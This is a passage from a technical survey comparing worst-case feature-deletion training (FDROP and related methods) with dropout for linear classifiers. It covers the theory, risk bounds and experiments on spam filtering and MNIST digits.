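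Like dropout training, the bundle method fits the weights to damaged copies. Dropout draws the damage at random, while FDROP recomputes it as the weights change. At least for linear classifiers, the method also weakens the objection from van der Maaten and colleagues that worst-case training requires too much computation.

### Why kernels do not carry over

SVMs can learn curved boundaries by means of a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two examples. It replaces the dot product, the sum of the products of matching features. The replacement works because the SVM's weights are a weighted sum of training examples, so that training and prediction need only dot products between examples. FDROP's weights have a different form:

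$$w = \sum_i a_i\,y_i\,x_i \circ (1-\lambda_i), \qquad 0 \le a_i \le C$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the share of feature $j$ that the solution deletes from example $i$. It can be a fraction when features tie for last place among the $K$ largest contributions.

The solver has to find the $\lambda_{ij}$ as well as the $a_i$, and every change to a deletion changes the kernel's values. With a nonlinear kernel, the problem is typically no longer convex, so a solver may return a suboptimal solution. Sorting contributions also stops working, because in a nonlinear model the effect of losing one feature can depend on which others remain. Neural networks have the same problem.

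### Why a shared mask is harder to find

FDROP's adversary can use the same mask for every example, so FDROP's guarantee also covers a weaker adversary that must do so. Training directly against a shared mask would keep the objective convex in the weights, because the maximum of convex functions is convex, but the worst mask is hard to find.

When each example has its own mask, the adversary only has to sort that example's features by their contribution to the margin. A shared mask is harder to choose because the adversary has to maximise a sum of hinge losses over all the examples, and the losses from separate deletions don't add up. Suppose an email's margin comes entirely from two suspicious words that each contribute 1.5. Deleting either word leaves a margin of 1.5 and no loss, but deleting both leaves a margin of 0 and a loss of 1. The adversary therefore can't rank words by the loss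 that each causes alone, and deleting a pair of words may cause a loss on one email and none on another.

Guarding a linear classifier against the loss of its $K$ strongest features on each example is easier than choosing the best $K$ features to keep. Feature selection takes a minimum over masks instead of the maximum used in worst-case training, and the minimum of several convex functions is generally not convex.

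### Features of unequal value

In the training problem of Dekel and colleagues, each feature $j$ has a value $v_j \ge 0$, and the values of the deleted features may total at most $N$. In their 2008 conference version, Dekel and colleagues suggest that the value can also represent the price of obtaining a feature, such as the cost of a medical test. $N$ could then be the most a clinic saves on one patient by skipping tests.

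Let $P$ be the total value of all features minus $N$, so that features worth at least $P$ always survive. For a surviving set $J$ with total value $V(J)$, the training problem is

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\Big(b + \sum_{j\in J} w_j x_{ij}\Big) \ge \frac{V(J)}{P} - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0, \quad |w_j| \le B$$

The first constraint must hold for every example and every set $J$ of features that the adversary could leave. The required margin rises with the total value of the surviving features. With 100 features worth 1 each and $N = 20$, the required margin is 1 after the largest permitted deletion and 1.25 when nothing is missing. FDROP requires only a margin of 1 after the worst deletion. The stricter requirement also prepares the classifier for milder losses, and it makes sense if many features carry overlapping information, since each surviving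 feature should then add some confidence.

Written out in full, the program is enormous. With only 20 features worth 1 each and $N = 5$, every training example needs 21,700 constraints. Dekel and colleagues shrink it in the same way as FDROP. For each example, only the surviving set that comes closest to breaking its constraint matters. Finding that set is a small optimisation problem, which becomes a linear program once the adversary may delete fractions of features. Its dual replaces all the constraints on $J$ with

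$$P\lambda_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} + y_i b \ge -\xi_i, \qquad y_i w_j x_{ij} - \frac{v_j}{P} \ge \lambda_i v_j - \alpha_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_i,\ \alpha_{ij} \ge 0$$

The new program has $O(nd)$ variables and constraints. It is an exact replacement if every value is 0 or 1 and $N$ is a whole number, because the worst deletion then never needs to split a feature. With other values, it may overestimate the worst-case loss. For example, if each feature has value 3 and $N = 4$, a real adversary can delete only one feature, but the new program allows one and a third. At most one feature is split per example, so for examples of length at most 1, the average loss is at most $B$ too high. An error of 0.1 would matter little, but an error of 1 could be as large as the loss from a misclassification.

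A solver designed for this structure takes time proportional to $nd^2$. Even so, Dekel and colleagues needed a server with 16 GB of memory for MNIST.

### The cap on weights and the weakness of sparse models

The condition $|w_j| \le B$ replaces the SVM's penalty on squared weights. If features lie between −1 and 1, deleting one feature lowers the margin by at most $B$. Ignoring the bias, a margin of 1 then requires at least $1/B$ surviving features, so with $B = 0.1$ the classifier must use at least ten.

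Developers often want the opposite, a *sparse* model that gives most features a weight of zero. Such a model is easy to read and takes little compute to run, and developers can produce one by penalising the absolute values of the weights during training. But if a linear model uses only five features and the adversary may delete five, the adversary can remove everything that supports the right answer, leaving only the bias and any evidence for the wrong answer. The unused features can't help, even if they contain the same information. Since the bias favours at most one class, the classifier gets every example of the other class wrong.

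The squared-weight penalty is less extreme, but it still allows a large weight on one feature if small weights elsewhere make up for it. The cap prevents any feature from getting a large weight, however well it predicts. Like dropout, the cap can't create redundancy, and if the data contain only one informative feature, it only makes the classifier less confident.

### A bound for new examples

FDROP limits the loss on the training set. Dekel and colleagues also bound the *risk*, which is the probability that the adversary can make the classifier wrong on a new example. Let $L$ be the share of training examples on which some permitted deletion pushes the margin below $\kappa V(J)/P$, for a chosen $\kappa > 0$. With probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of the training set, every classifier that respects the cap satisfies

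$$\text{risk} \le L + \sqrt{\frac{2L\beta}{n-1}} + \frac{2\beta}{n-1}, \qquad \beta = \ln\frac{n}{\eta} + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \ln\max\Big(\frac{4PB}{\kappa v_j},\,1\Big)$$

The theorem assumes features between −1 and 1, positive values $v_j$ and no bias. It also assumes that new examples, before the adversary deletes any features, come from the same source as the training examples.

Suppose there are 50 features worth 1 each, with $N = 10$, $B = 0.1$, $\kappa = 1$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $L = 0.05$. With 10,000 training examples, the bound on the risk is about 12%. With 1,000 it is about 47%, which is almost useless for a two-class problem. Lowering the cap reduces $\beta$, but it also makes the required margins harder to reach, so $L$ may rise.

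### A faster method

To avoid the large linear program, Dekel and colleagues adapt the Perceptron, an algorithm that learns from one example at a time. For each example, the adversary removes the permitted set of features whose loss does the most damage. If the loss is positive, the algorithm adjusts the weights of the remaining features towards the correct label and clips any weight that exceeds the cap. The final classifier averages the weights from all the steps.

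The Perceptron method doesn't need to keep the whole training set in memory. It also guarantees that, if the absolute feature values of each example sum to at most 1, its average worst-case loss during training exceeds that of the best fixed classifier under the same cap by at most $B\sqrt{2(d+1)/n}$. Another bound covers new examples. In experiments, the method was slightly less accurate than the linear program when features were deleted.

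### Adversaries between random and worst-case

Some adversaries choose the distribution of the noise but not the values drawn from it. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, a master's thesis that Globerson supervised, replaces each training example with a Gaussian distribution centred on it. The adversary chooses the distribution's shape within a limit on its total variance, and training minimises the hinge loss averaged over the distribution. Only noise that changes the score can do harm, so the adversary puts all the variance in the direction of the weight vector. The standard deviation of the score is then proportional to the length of that vector, $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$, so training penalises large weights, as it does in an SVM.

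In *A Simple Geometric Interpretation of SVM using Stochastic Adversaries* (2012), Livni, Crammer and Globerson show that, for two classes, an ordinary SVM is the best defence against an adversary that may choose any noise distribution with a given variance. With more than two classes, training against this adversary is equivalent to using a penalty that depends on the largest of the classes' weight vectors, whereas the usual multiclass SVM adds up the squares of all the weights.

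An SVM is thus already the best defence against an adversary that adds noise centred on zero, yet it did little better than chance in the experiment where both copies of the label were deleted. Such noise leaves the margin unchanged on average, whereas worst-case deletion lowers every margin, so a classifier that withstands the noise may not withstand the deletion.

Torkamani (2016) gives a reason to prepare for average damage even when an adversary exists. Ordinary attackers often lack the computing power or the knowledge of the model to find the best attack, so they try many random changes and hope that one works. Minimising the expected loss makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but it is a weaker defence if the attacker can easily make many attempts. A spammer who sends 30 versions of an email, each with a random tenth of its words removed, has about a 96% chance of removing "hurricane"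 from at least one.

Teo and colleagues also train against the worst case, but let the developer decide what the adversary can do. Their loss for each example is the largest over a chosen set of transformations, such as small rotations of an image or deletions of words. The loss is convex for linear classifiers whatever the set contains, and training needs only a way to find the worst transformation of each example. This flexibility partly answers another complaint from van der Maaten and colleagues, that worst-case methods are tied to particular kinds of corruption. The developer can also give less weight to errors on severely damaged examples, which moves the objective away from the strict worst case.

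One version, FSCALE, multiplies up to $K$ features by factors between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. Setting $l = 0$ and $u = 1$ gives FDROP. With $l = 0.5$ and $u = 1.5$, the adversary can halve the count of a suspicious word or increase the count of a reassuring one by half. As before, sorting the contributions finds the worst choice, in time proportional to $d\log d$. FSCALE still can't represent a spammer who adds new words, because multiplying a count of zero leaves it at zero.

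### What the guarantee covers

A wrong prediction has a hinge loss of at least 1, so if the average worst-case loss on the training set is 0.1, deleting any $K$ or fewer features from each example can make the classifier wrong on at most 10% of those examples. This limit holds whatever causes the deletions, as long as the classifier receives zeros in place of the missing features.

Another classifier may still do better under random deletion. In *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, for instance, an SVM trained with dropout made fewer errors than FDROP when more than 10% of pixels were missing at random.

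The guarantee no longer holds when more features are deleted than the budget allows. The even filter has no loss with one word missing, a loss of 0.5 with two missing, and a wrong answer with three missing. A cap on the weights makes the decline more gradual, since each further deletion adds at most $B$ to the loss when features lie between −1 and 1. Dekel and colleagues note that a spammer who keeps changing features will eventually force any filter to be redesigned, but that a robust one lasts longer.

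Altered values can do more harm than missing ones. Reversing a feature's sign removes its contribution, as deletion does, but also adds an equal one for the wrong class. Dekel and colleagues extend their guarantee to the case where the adversary selects features and independent, mean-zero random noise between −1 and 1 replaces their values. For $N$ such features worth 1 each, an additional margin of $B\sqrt{2N\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ keeps the added risk below $\varepsilon$. With $B = 0.1$, $N = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this margin is about 2.4. An adversary who also chose the new values could lower the margin by up to 10, because the changes would all push in the same direction instead of partly cancelling.

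Worst-case training also doesn't guarantee the best accuracy on complete data. The adversary may delete nothing, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss on complete examples, but that bound can be far too high to be useful. Suppose one blood test diagnoses a disease perfectly, 19 others are irrelevant, and half the patients are ill. With $K = 1$, the adversary can remove the useful test from every patient. Given enough training data, the lowest possible average worst-case loss is 1, and FDROP reaches it by setting every weight to zero, so the classifier ignores the useful test even when its result is available.

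In the volume edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, Globerson and his co-authors acknowledge that the adversary may be too strong, for example when no features go missing or when there is plenty of training data. They choose $K$ by cross-validation, which can select $K = 0$ if protection against deletion doesn't improve validation performance. For the blood tests, complete validation data would favour $K = 0$, and the model would use the useful test again. But the same data would favour $K = 0$ even if that test were about to become unavailable.

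## Where the two kinds of training lead to different classifiers

Random dropout and worst-case training both discourage a classifier from relying on a single feature, but to different degrees. How much the resulting classifiers differ depends mainly on how evenly the useful evidence is spread across the features.

### One strong word or ten weak ones

Suppose two spam filters flag an email when its score exceeds 5, and both give the same email a score of 10. One filter is top-heavy, with one word contributing 5.5 and nine others contributing 0.5 each. The other is balanced, with ten words contributing 1 each.

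If two of the ten words are deleted, the balanced filter's score always falls to 8, so it still catches the email. The top-heavy filter's score falls to 9 if both are minor words, but if one is the strong word, it falls to 4 and the filter misses the email. Nine of the 45 possible pairs include the strong word, so random deletion causes a miss 20% of the time, while an adversary can cause one every time by choosing one of those nine pairs.

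If the top-heavy filter's remaining 4.5 points are spread over 99 minor words instead of nine, a random pair of deleted words includes the strong word only 2% of the time, down from 20%. A developer who tested only random deletions would see a tenfold improvement, even though the adversary still always succeeds.

These figures assume that exactly two words go missing. Dropout with a fixed $q$ removes the strong word with probability $q$, however many other words there are. To delete $K$ of $d$ words on average, a developer sets $q = K/d$. For two words in 100, $q$ is 0.02, so training rarely includes an email without its strong word. A higher $q$ removes the strong word more often but also removes many more minor words.

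Heavy random deletion can reverse the ranking of the two filters. The top-heavy filter catches the email whenever the strong word survives, because that word's score of 5.5 is enough by itself. If five of the original ten words are deleted at random, the top-heavy filter fails half the time, while the balanced filter always fails because its score drops to exactly 5. But an adversary needs to delete only one word to defeat the top-heavy filter and five to defeat the balanced one.

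### Average damage and worst damage

The same comparison works for any set of positive contributions $c_1, \dots, c_d$ with total $C$. A random choice of $K$ features includes each feature with probability $K/d$, while the worst choice takes the $K$ largest contributions:

$$\text{average loss of score} = \frac{K}{d}\,C, \qquad \text{worst loss of score} = c_{(1)} + \dots + c_{(K)}$$

Here $c_{(1)}$ is the largest contribution, $c_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. The average of the $K$ largest contributions is at least the average of all $d$, so the worst loss is never below the average loss. For $K$ between 1 and $d-1$, the two losses are equal only if all the contributions are equal. At the other extreme, when $K$ features supply the entire score, the worst loss is $d/K$ times the average loss.

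With two of ten words deleted, both filters lose 2 points on average, but the worst loss is 6 points for the top-heavy filter and 2 for the balanced one. Dropout still penalizes them differently, because its penalty depends on the variance of the score. The loss has a standard deviation of 2 points in the top-heavy filter and zero in the balanced one.

A similar gap appears when noise alters features slightly instead of deleting them. In an example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the smallest change that flips a linear classifier's prediction stays at 0.1 as the number of features grows, while the amount of random noise the classifier tolerates rises. With 2,500 features, it tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as that smallest change.

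*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) also analyses a case between random and worst-case noise, called "semi-random" noise, where an attacker picks the worst change from a randomly limited set of directions. The equivalent for deletion is a spammer who can edit only a randomly chosen subset of the words. If that subset is 30 of the 100 words, it includes the strong word 30% of the time.

### How far dropout spreads the weight

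Dropout moves weight from a dominant feature to weaker ones that carry the same information, but only part of the way. Suppose a linear model predicts a number $y$ whose mean square is 1. One "clean" feature equals $y$ exactly, and ten noisy features equal $y$ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $a$ be the clean feature's weight, $b$ the weight of each noisy feature, and $r = \delta/(1-\delta)$ the factor in the dropout penalty. With squared loss, dropout minimises

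$$(1-a-10b)^2 + 10\sigma^2 b^2 + r\big[a^2 + 10(1+\sigma^2)b^2\big]$$

The first two terms are the error on complete data, and the bracket is the penalty. Setting the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ to zero gives

$$r\,a = 1-a-10b, \qquad \big[\sigma^2 + r(1+\sigma^2)\big]\,b = 1-a-10b$$

The right-hand sides are the same, so

$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{\sigma^2 + r(1+\sigma^2)}{r} = 1 + \sigma^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}$$

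The general formula from Blanchet and colleagues gives the same ratio. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the clean feature gets 11 times the weight of a noisy one at $\delta = 0.1$ and 3 times the weight at $\delta = 0.5$. The table compares these solutions with equal weights of 1/11. The last column gives the error when the clean feature is missing and the model does not rescale the others.

| Weights | Clean feature's weight | Each noisy feature's weight | Clean feature's share | Squared error, complete data | Squared error, clean feature missing |
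|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, $\delta = 0.1$ | 0.495 | 0.045 | 52% | 0.023 | 0.323 |
| Dropout, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.188 | 0.063 | 23% | 0.074 | 0.180 |
| Equal | 0.091 | 0.091 | 9% | 0.083 | 0.091 |

An adversary who has to remove the same single feature from every example would choose the clean one in all three cases. No linear model can then have an error below 1/11 (0.091), the lowest possible with the ten noisy features. Equal weights reach this limit, so they are a worst-case solution for this adversary. But on complete data, their error is more than three times that of dropout at $\delta = 0.1$. Raising the dropout rate narrows the difference but never removes it. Even as $\delta$ approaches 1, the clean feature still has twice the weight of a noisy one.

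With logistic loss, dropout can take weight away from a feature the classifier needs. Helmbold and Long show this with two features and three kinds of example, all with positive labels: (10, −1), (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1). Equal weights classify all three correctly. But when dropout removes the first feature, the remaining −1 in the first two kinds counts against the positive label. At dropout rates of 1/3 or more, training therefore lowers the second weight so much that the classifier gets the third kind wrong.

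Some recent sensor experiments with *modality dropout*, which hides all the data from one source at once, also show partial spreading. *PULSE* (2026), a dataset of people's daily activities, includes a test of a network trained with and without modality dropout. Without it, losing the motion-capture data lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by about 18 percentage points, and losing the inertial sensors lowered it by 9.6. With dropout, the losses were 14.2 and 4.2 points. Dropout more than halved the damage from losing the weaker source but reduced the damage from losing the stronger one by only about a fifth. Motion capture may also carry information that no other sensor has.

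*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) compares random dropout with a targeted version that chooses which input to hide based on how much the robot's control policy depends on it. Random dropout hid vision, language and the robot's own state equally often, and the policy still depended mainly on vision. The targeted version hid vision in 51% of steps, the robot's state in 45% and language in 5%, and the policy came to depend on the three more evenly. That result is partly built into the method, which uses the same measure of dependence to choose what to hide.

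Developers can also make the weights more even directly. Dekel and colleagues cap the weights, while *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) penalises the largest weight in an Android malware detector.

### Features that are equally useful only on average

Features with equal weights can still contribute unequally, because their values vary between examples. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies an extreme case. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each of $d$ features equals the label divided by $\sqrt{d}$, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Each feature is almost useless alone, but together they allow an error rate of 16%.

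The attacker in this model can replace the values of $K$ features with anything. For large $d$, if $K$ is below roughly $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, a classifier can do almost as well as it would without an attacker by discarding the $K$ largest and $K$ smallest products of weight and feature value before adding up the rest. Above that threshold, no classifier does better than guessing. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) finds a similar threshold for other kinds of noise.

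The attacker replaces some of the features that point towards the correct label, with probabilities chosen so that the result has the same distribution for both labels. The replacement values can come from any distribution, including all zeros, so deletion is enough. The attack replaces about $0.8\sqrt{d}$ features on average. With 10,000 features, deleting about 80 well-chosen ones therefore removes all information about the label, whereas deleting 80 at random raises the best possible error rate only from 15.9% to 16.0%. This difference arises even though all the features are equally useful on average.

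Delgosha and colleagues also consider a model in which one feature is more informative than the rest. They find that their classifier withstands larger attacks if it ignores that feature, because an attacker could change the feature's value to strongly indicate the wrong label. An attacker who can only delete features can't do this, so there is much less reason to ignore the informative feature.

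### From random failures to worst-case failures

We can infer little about the worst case from a low failure rate under random deletion, but a substantial failure rate suggests that worst-case deletion would cause failures more often. This follows from *concentration of measure*, which means that in a space with many independent dimensions, most random points lie fairly close to any set that is not too improbable. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses this to show that attackers can turn occasional errors into frequent ones by changing relatively few parts of an input or a training set.

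Their argument also applies to dropout masks, because dropout draws each entry of a mask independently. For a given classifier and example, let $p$ be the probability that a random mask causes an error. Count one change each time a mask deletes another feature or restores a missing one. Then

$$\text{share of masks within } b \text{ changes of a failing mask} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/d}}{p}$$

For an image with 784 pixels and $p = 0.01$, at least 99% of random masks are within 85 changes of one that causes an error. The average distance to such a mask is at most $\sqrt{d\ln(1/p)/2}$, or about 42 changes. These bounds grow with $\sqrt{d}$, so they are a smaller fraction of the image when there are more pixels. With 100 times as many pixels, the 85-change bound becomes 850, which is about 1% of the image instead of 11%.

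The bound also implies that errors under random deletion must be very rare for randomly masked images to withstand further attack. For half of the masked 784-pixel images to withstand any 85 changes, $p$ can be at most about 0.02%.

A nearby failing mask may still be hard to find. In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) note that randomly sampling points near the starting point will probably miss it, and they give an efficient algorithm that finds one by using the results of earlier tries to choose later ones. For a linear classifier, an attacker who knows the weights can sort the features by their contributions instead.

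The bound counts both deleted and restored features, but an attacker may only be able to delete features. This makes no difference if every contribution is positive. The attacker can delete every feature that is missing under the nearby failing mask and leave the other missing features as they are. The score is then no higher than under the failing mask, so the classifier still fails. But if some features point towards the wrong label, the attacker may need to restore one to cause the error.

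A more important limitation is that the bound counts deletions from a typical random mask, not from the complete input. Suppose a classifier uses 784 equally useful pixels and fails when at least half are missing. At $q = 0.5$, about half of all random masks cause an error, and nearly all the others would cause one after at most a few dozen more deletions. But an attacker who starts from the complete image has to delete 392 pixels.

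For complete inputs, counting deletions gives a weaker result. At $q = 0.1$, a random mask deletes about 78 of the 784 pixels on average, and the probability that it deletes more than 100 is below 1%. If 1% of masks cause an error, at least one of them deletes 100 pixels or fewer, so an attacker who can delete up to 100 pixels can make the classifier err on that image.

Gaussian noise gives a stronger result for the original input. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers a linear image classifier with 3,072 inputs that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per input. The nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. The error rate can be used to find the distance from the original image to the nearest error because the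 noise is centred on that image. Dropout masks instead centre on images with a fraction $q$ of their features missing, so the classifier may fail because too much evidence is gone.

### When the two kinds of training agree

Random and worst-case training favour similar classifiers when many features contribute about equally to each example and whichever features survive deletion are enough for a correct decision. However, protection against the two kinds of deletion requires different amounts of redundancy. If three features are exact copies, dropout with $q = 0.1$ removes all three only once in 1,000 draws on average, but an adversary with $K = 3$ can always remove them all. Adding a fourth copy ensures that at least one survives the adversary's deletions.

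The two kinds of training diverge most when a few of many features dominate and the deletion budget is small. Random deletion then rarely removes a dominant feature, so the feature's value on complete data can outweigh the occasional error, but an adversary can delete it every time. As the budget grows, random deletion also removes most of the score, and the gap narrows. In the ten-word top-heavy filter, deleting one word lowers the score by 1 point on average and 5.5 at worst, while deleting nine lowers it by 9 on average and 9.5 at worst.

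## Experiments with linear classifiers

A classifier that can fit its training data with a few strong features tends to learn little from the others. O'Sullivan, Langford and colleagues give the example of a neural network trained to steer a car, which typically learns to follow the edges of the road and ignore the painted stripes, even though the stripes would help when a passing truck hides the edges. From 2006 on, researchers tested whether worst-case training and dropout correct this fault in linear classifiers.

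### FDROP against an ordinary SVM

Globerson and Roweis first tried FDROP on artificial data with 20 features. The rule that generated the labels gave one feature a weight of 5 and the other 19 a weight of −2 each, so any sensible training method would rely heavily on the first feature. They trained an SVM and FDROP (with $K = 1$) on complete data, then deleted the strong feature from test examples with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1. The SVM's error rate rose with this probability, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant.

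During training, FDROP's simulated adversary had deleted the same feature from every positive example where its value was 1. Globerson and Roweis picked the feature for its large weight, so this test resembles a deliberate attack more than their later tests do.

They next chose 12 pairs of MNIST digits that are hard to tell apart, such as 4 and 9, on which an SVM had an error rate above 5%. For each pair, they trained on only 50 images per digit, chose the settings on 200 other images and tested on 300 more. They repeated this with 20 random samples and removed between 0 and 150 pixels from the test images. As they removed more pixels, FDROP's error rate rose less than the SVM's.

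FDROP's adversary deleted the most harmful pixels during training, whereas the test deleted pixels at random. With $K = 50$, for example, the adversary erased the parts of an 8 that distinguish it from a 5. For the pair 4 and 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best value of $K$ was 25. Globerson and Roweis warn that $K$ need not be close to the number of missing pixels, because $K$ counts worst-case deletions and the test's deletions were random. If the 50 pixels are chosen uniformly from the 784, they include on average only one or two of the 25 most harmful. Training with $K = 25$ therefore prepared the classifier for much worse damage than occurred in the test. It may still have helped because 100 images are very few for 784 features, and spreading the weight across features also reduces overfitting.

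The spam tests also used 50 training examples. One dataset was the public Spambase collection of 4,601 emails. The other was 5,000 emails from the mailbox of one of the two researchers, with each email described by 185 terms. About 40% of the emails in each dataset were spam. On Spambase, FDROP beat the SVM even with no words missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest that either the data changed over time or the SVM overfitted. Overfitting seems likely, since the training set had fewer emails than features.

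On the private emails, FDROP did better with up to 20 words missing. Beyond that, both classifiers' error rates approached the share of the less common class, which is the error rate of a filter that always predicts the more common one. This is surprising if the deletions were spread evenly over the vocabulary, because losing 20 of 185 terms would leave nearly 90% of the words in a typical email. It would make more sense if the test deleted only words that the email contained, but the paper doesn't specify this. It describes the spam tests as having the same setting as the digit test, so the words were presumably chosen at random, whereas a spammer would choose them more carefully.

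### Dropout on undamaged data

Van der Maaten and colleagues intended marginalised corrupted features (MCF), their exact version of dropout training, to reduce overfitting as well as to prepare for missing inputs. Many of their tests therefore used complete data.

In one experiment, a classifier labeled Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. Each of four kinds of product had about 2,000 training reviews and 20,000 word features, so overfitting was a serious risk. Dropout reduced test errors by up to 22%. The best deletion rates were around 0.8 or 0.9, and errors rose steeply above 0.9. Van der Maaten and colleagues attribute the high rates to the small proportion of words that express an opinion. When they sorted web pages into 16 topics, dropout reduced errors by up to 25% and helped at every training set size they tried.

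Dropout also helped with images and DNA sequences. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, it lowered the error rate from 32.5% to 29.4% with logistic loss, but only from 32.6% to 32.3% with squared loss. In the task of finding certain boundaries in DNA sequences, it removed about 15% of the errors, and the best deletion rates were between 0.15 and 0.4. In many of the experiments, the best setting for the usual penalty on squared weights was zero when dropout was used.

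*Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to the hinge loss. Its Dropout-SVM lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 32.2% to 29.4% and did about as well as MCF with logistic loss on Amazon reviews. A longer paper on the same method, *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, also tests dropout on predicting ratings from hotel reviews. Dropout improved those predictions at deletion rates up to 0.8 and worked best between 0.1 and 0.5.

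Since these test examples were complete, the gains show that dropout protects against overfitting but don't directly measure how well it handles missing inputs. They also make comparisons on damaged data harder to interpret, because a classifier trained with dropout might score higher on that data only because it overfits less.

If a developer chooses the deletion rate $\delta$ for accuracy on complete data, any protection against deletion is a by-product, and its strength will vary from task to task with the best rate. Higher rates spread the weight more evenly, as in the earlier model with one clean feature and ten noisy ones, so a classifier tuned for Amazon reviews may rely much less on its strongest features than one tuned for DNA.

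### Dropout against FDROP

To test the effect of missing inputs, van der Maaten and colleagues used all ten MNIST digits, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They set a growing percentage of the test pixels to zero at random. With half the pixels missing, dropout reduced errors by 40% for squared loss, 47% for exponential loss and 60% for logistic loss.

Each of these figures compares a classifier trained with dropout to one trained with the same loss but without dropout. The ordinary SVM did better on this dataset than the standard classifiers with the other three losses, so the gains over an SVM were smaller.

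With logistic loss, dropout made fewer errors than FDROP at every deletion level. With squared and exponential loss, dropout beat FDROP only when many pixels were missing. FDROP was only modestly better than the ordinary SVM, possibly because training on 60,000 images leaves less overfitting to prevent than training on the 100 images per pair that Globerson and Roweis used.

Van der Maaten and colleagues concluded that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst case when features may be missing. However, they compared dropout with logistic loss to worst-case training with hinge loss, so the choice of loss could have affected the result.

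Dropout-SVM largely removes this problem because it uses the same hinge loss as FDROP, although it minimises an upper bound on the average loss, which has no simple exact formula. Chen and colleagues repeated the MNIST test and found that Dropout-SVM consistently beat both FDROP and the ordinary SVM when more than 10% of pixels were missing. It also beat the classifiers trained with dropout and logistic loss, especially when more than half the pixels were missing. The difference in losses therefore doesn't explain why dropout did better than FDROP.

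Reduced overfitting probably doesn't explain it either. If it did, Dropout-SVM should also have had a clear lead with few or no pixels missing, but it was consistently better only when more than 10% were missing. More likely, dropout had prepared the classifier for missing pixels. The longer paper also tested classifiers with one layer of hidden units, where dropout helped consistently when more than 20% of the pixels were missing.

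### Is the average case the better one to train for?

The MNIST results support the conclusion of van der Maaten and colleagues only for random deletion, because the test damaged images in nearly the same way as dropout does during training, while FDROP trains classifiers to handle a different kind of damage.

FDROP also has no suitable budget $K$ at high deletion levels. Half of an MNIST image is 392 pixels, but a typical digit has ink on only about 150. An adversary with $K = 392$ could erase every stroke, and no classifier can learn from blank images. $K$ therefore has to be much smaller than the number of pixels deleted at test time, so FDROP's guarantee doesn't cover the test. Dropout can train at the full deletion rate because randomly deleting half of the pixels leaves about half of the ink.

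The tuning also helped, because the validation images had the same level of damage as the test images. Chen and colleagues tuned their classifiers in the same way. Van der Maaten and colleagues give the example of a search engine that drops features when they take too long to compute. Its developers could measure how often this happens and train accordingly. But a developer who doesn't know how many sensors will fail has to choose one setting in advance. The experiments don't show how a classifier tuned for 50% deletion performs at 10%, or the reverse. Van der Maaten and colleagues also don't report how they set $K$ for FDROP.

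They also prefer the average case because they consider worst-case deletion much rarer in practice. That may well be true of broken sensors, but an experiment in which the researchers themselves delete pixels at random can't establish it, or show how the two methods compare when someone deletes features on purpose.

### An adversary with full knowledge

Dekel and colleagues tested deliberate deletion with an adversary that attacked each classifier separately, using that classifier's weights. For every test example, the adversary ranked the features by their contribution to the correct answer divided by their assigned value, then deleted them in that order until the budget ran out. When features have different values, this method may miss the most harmful combination, but it still does far more damage than random deletion.

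They compared their two training methods, the linear program and the modified Perceptron, with an ordinary SVM and with the faster version of FDROP from Teo and colleagues. For the two digit datasets, they averaged the results over all 45 pairs of digits.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Result under worst-case deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 10 | New methods tied with FDROP; all beat the SVM |
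| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | New methods tied with FDROP and beat the SVM |
| USPS digits | 9,298 | 256 | New methods beat FDROP and the SVM |
| MNIST digits | 70,000 | 784 | New methods beat FDROP and the SVM |

Worst-case training helped against the adversary on all four datasets, but the choice of method mattered only for the digits. Dekel and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the digit images, which have many overlapping features, so a cap on the weights can spread the evidence widely. The breast cancer and spam data leave little room for improvement over FDROP.

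One of their artificial datasets casts some doubt on this explanation. It had 40 features, all computed from the same three underlying numbers with added noise. Without the noise, any three features would have been enough to classify every example correctly. Despite this redundancy, the linear program and FDROP withstood deletion about equally well, and both did much better than the SVM. The linear program did better than FDROP only when the adversary replaced features with random noise instead of deleting them.

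The way Dekel and colleagues assigned values to the features may also explain the digit results. With equal values, an adversary with even a small budget could ruin every MNIST classifier, including those trained for the worst case, so the researchers gave informative pixels higher values, which meant that deleting them used more of the budget. They estimated how informative each pixel is about the digit on its own and set its value in proportion, scaled so that the average value was 1. For example, an adversary with a budget of 40 can delete forty pixels with a value of 1, but only ten central pixels if each has a value of 4.

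They justify the unequal values by suggesting that an engineer could install more reliable sensors for the important pixels. This makes sense for hardware, but unequal values protect less against an attacker who can erase any part of an image equally easily. The result with equal values is more relevant to that attacker, and it suggests that worst-case training of a linear classifier offers little protection on MNIST.

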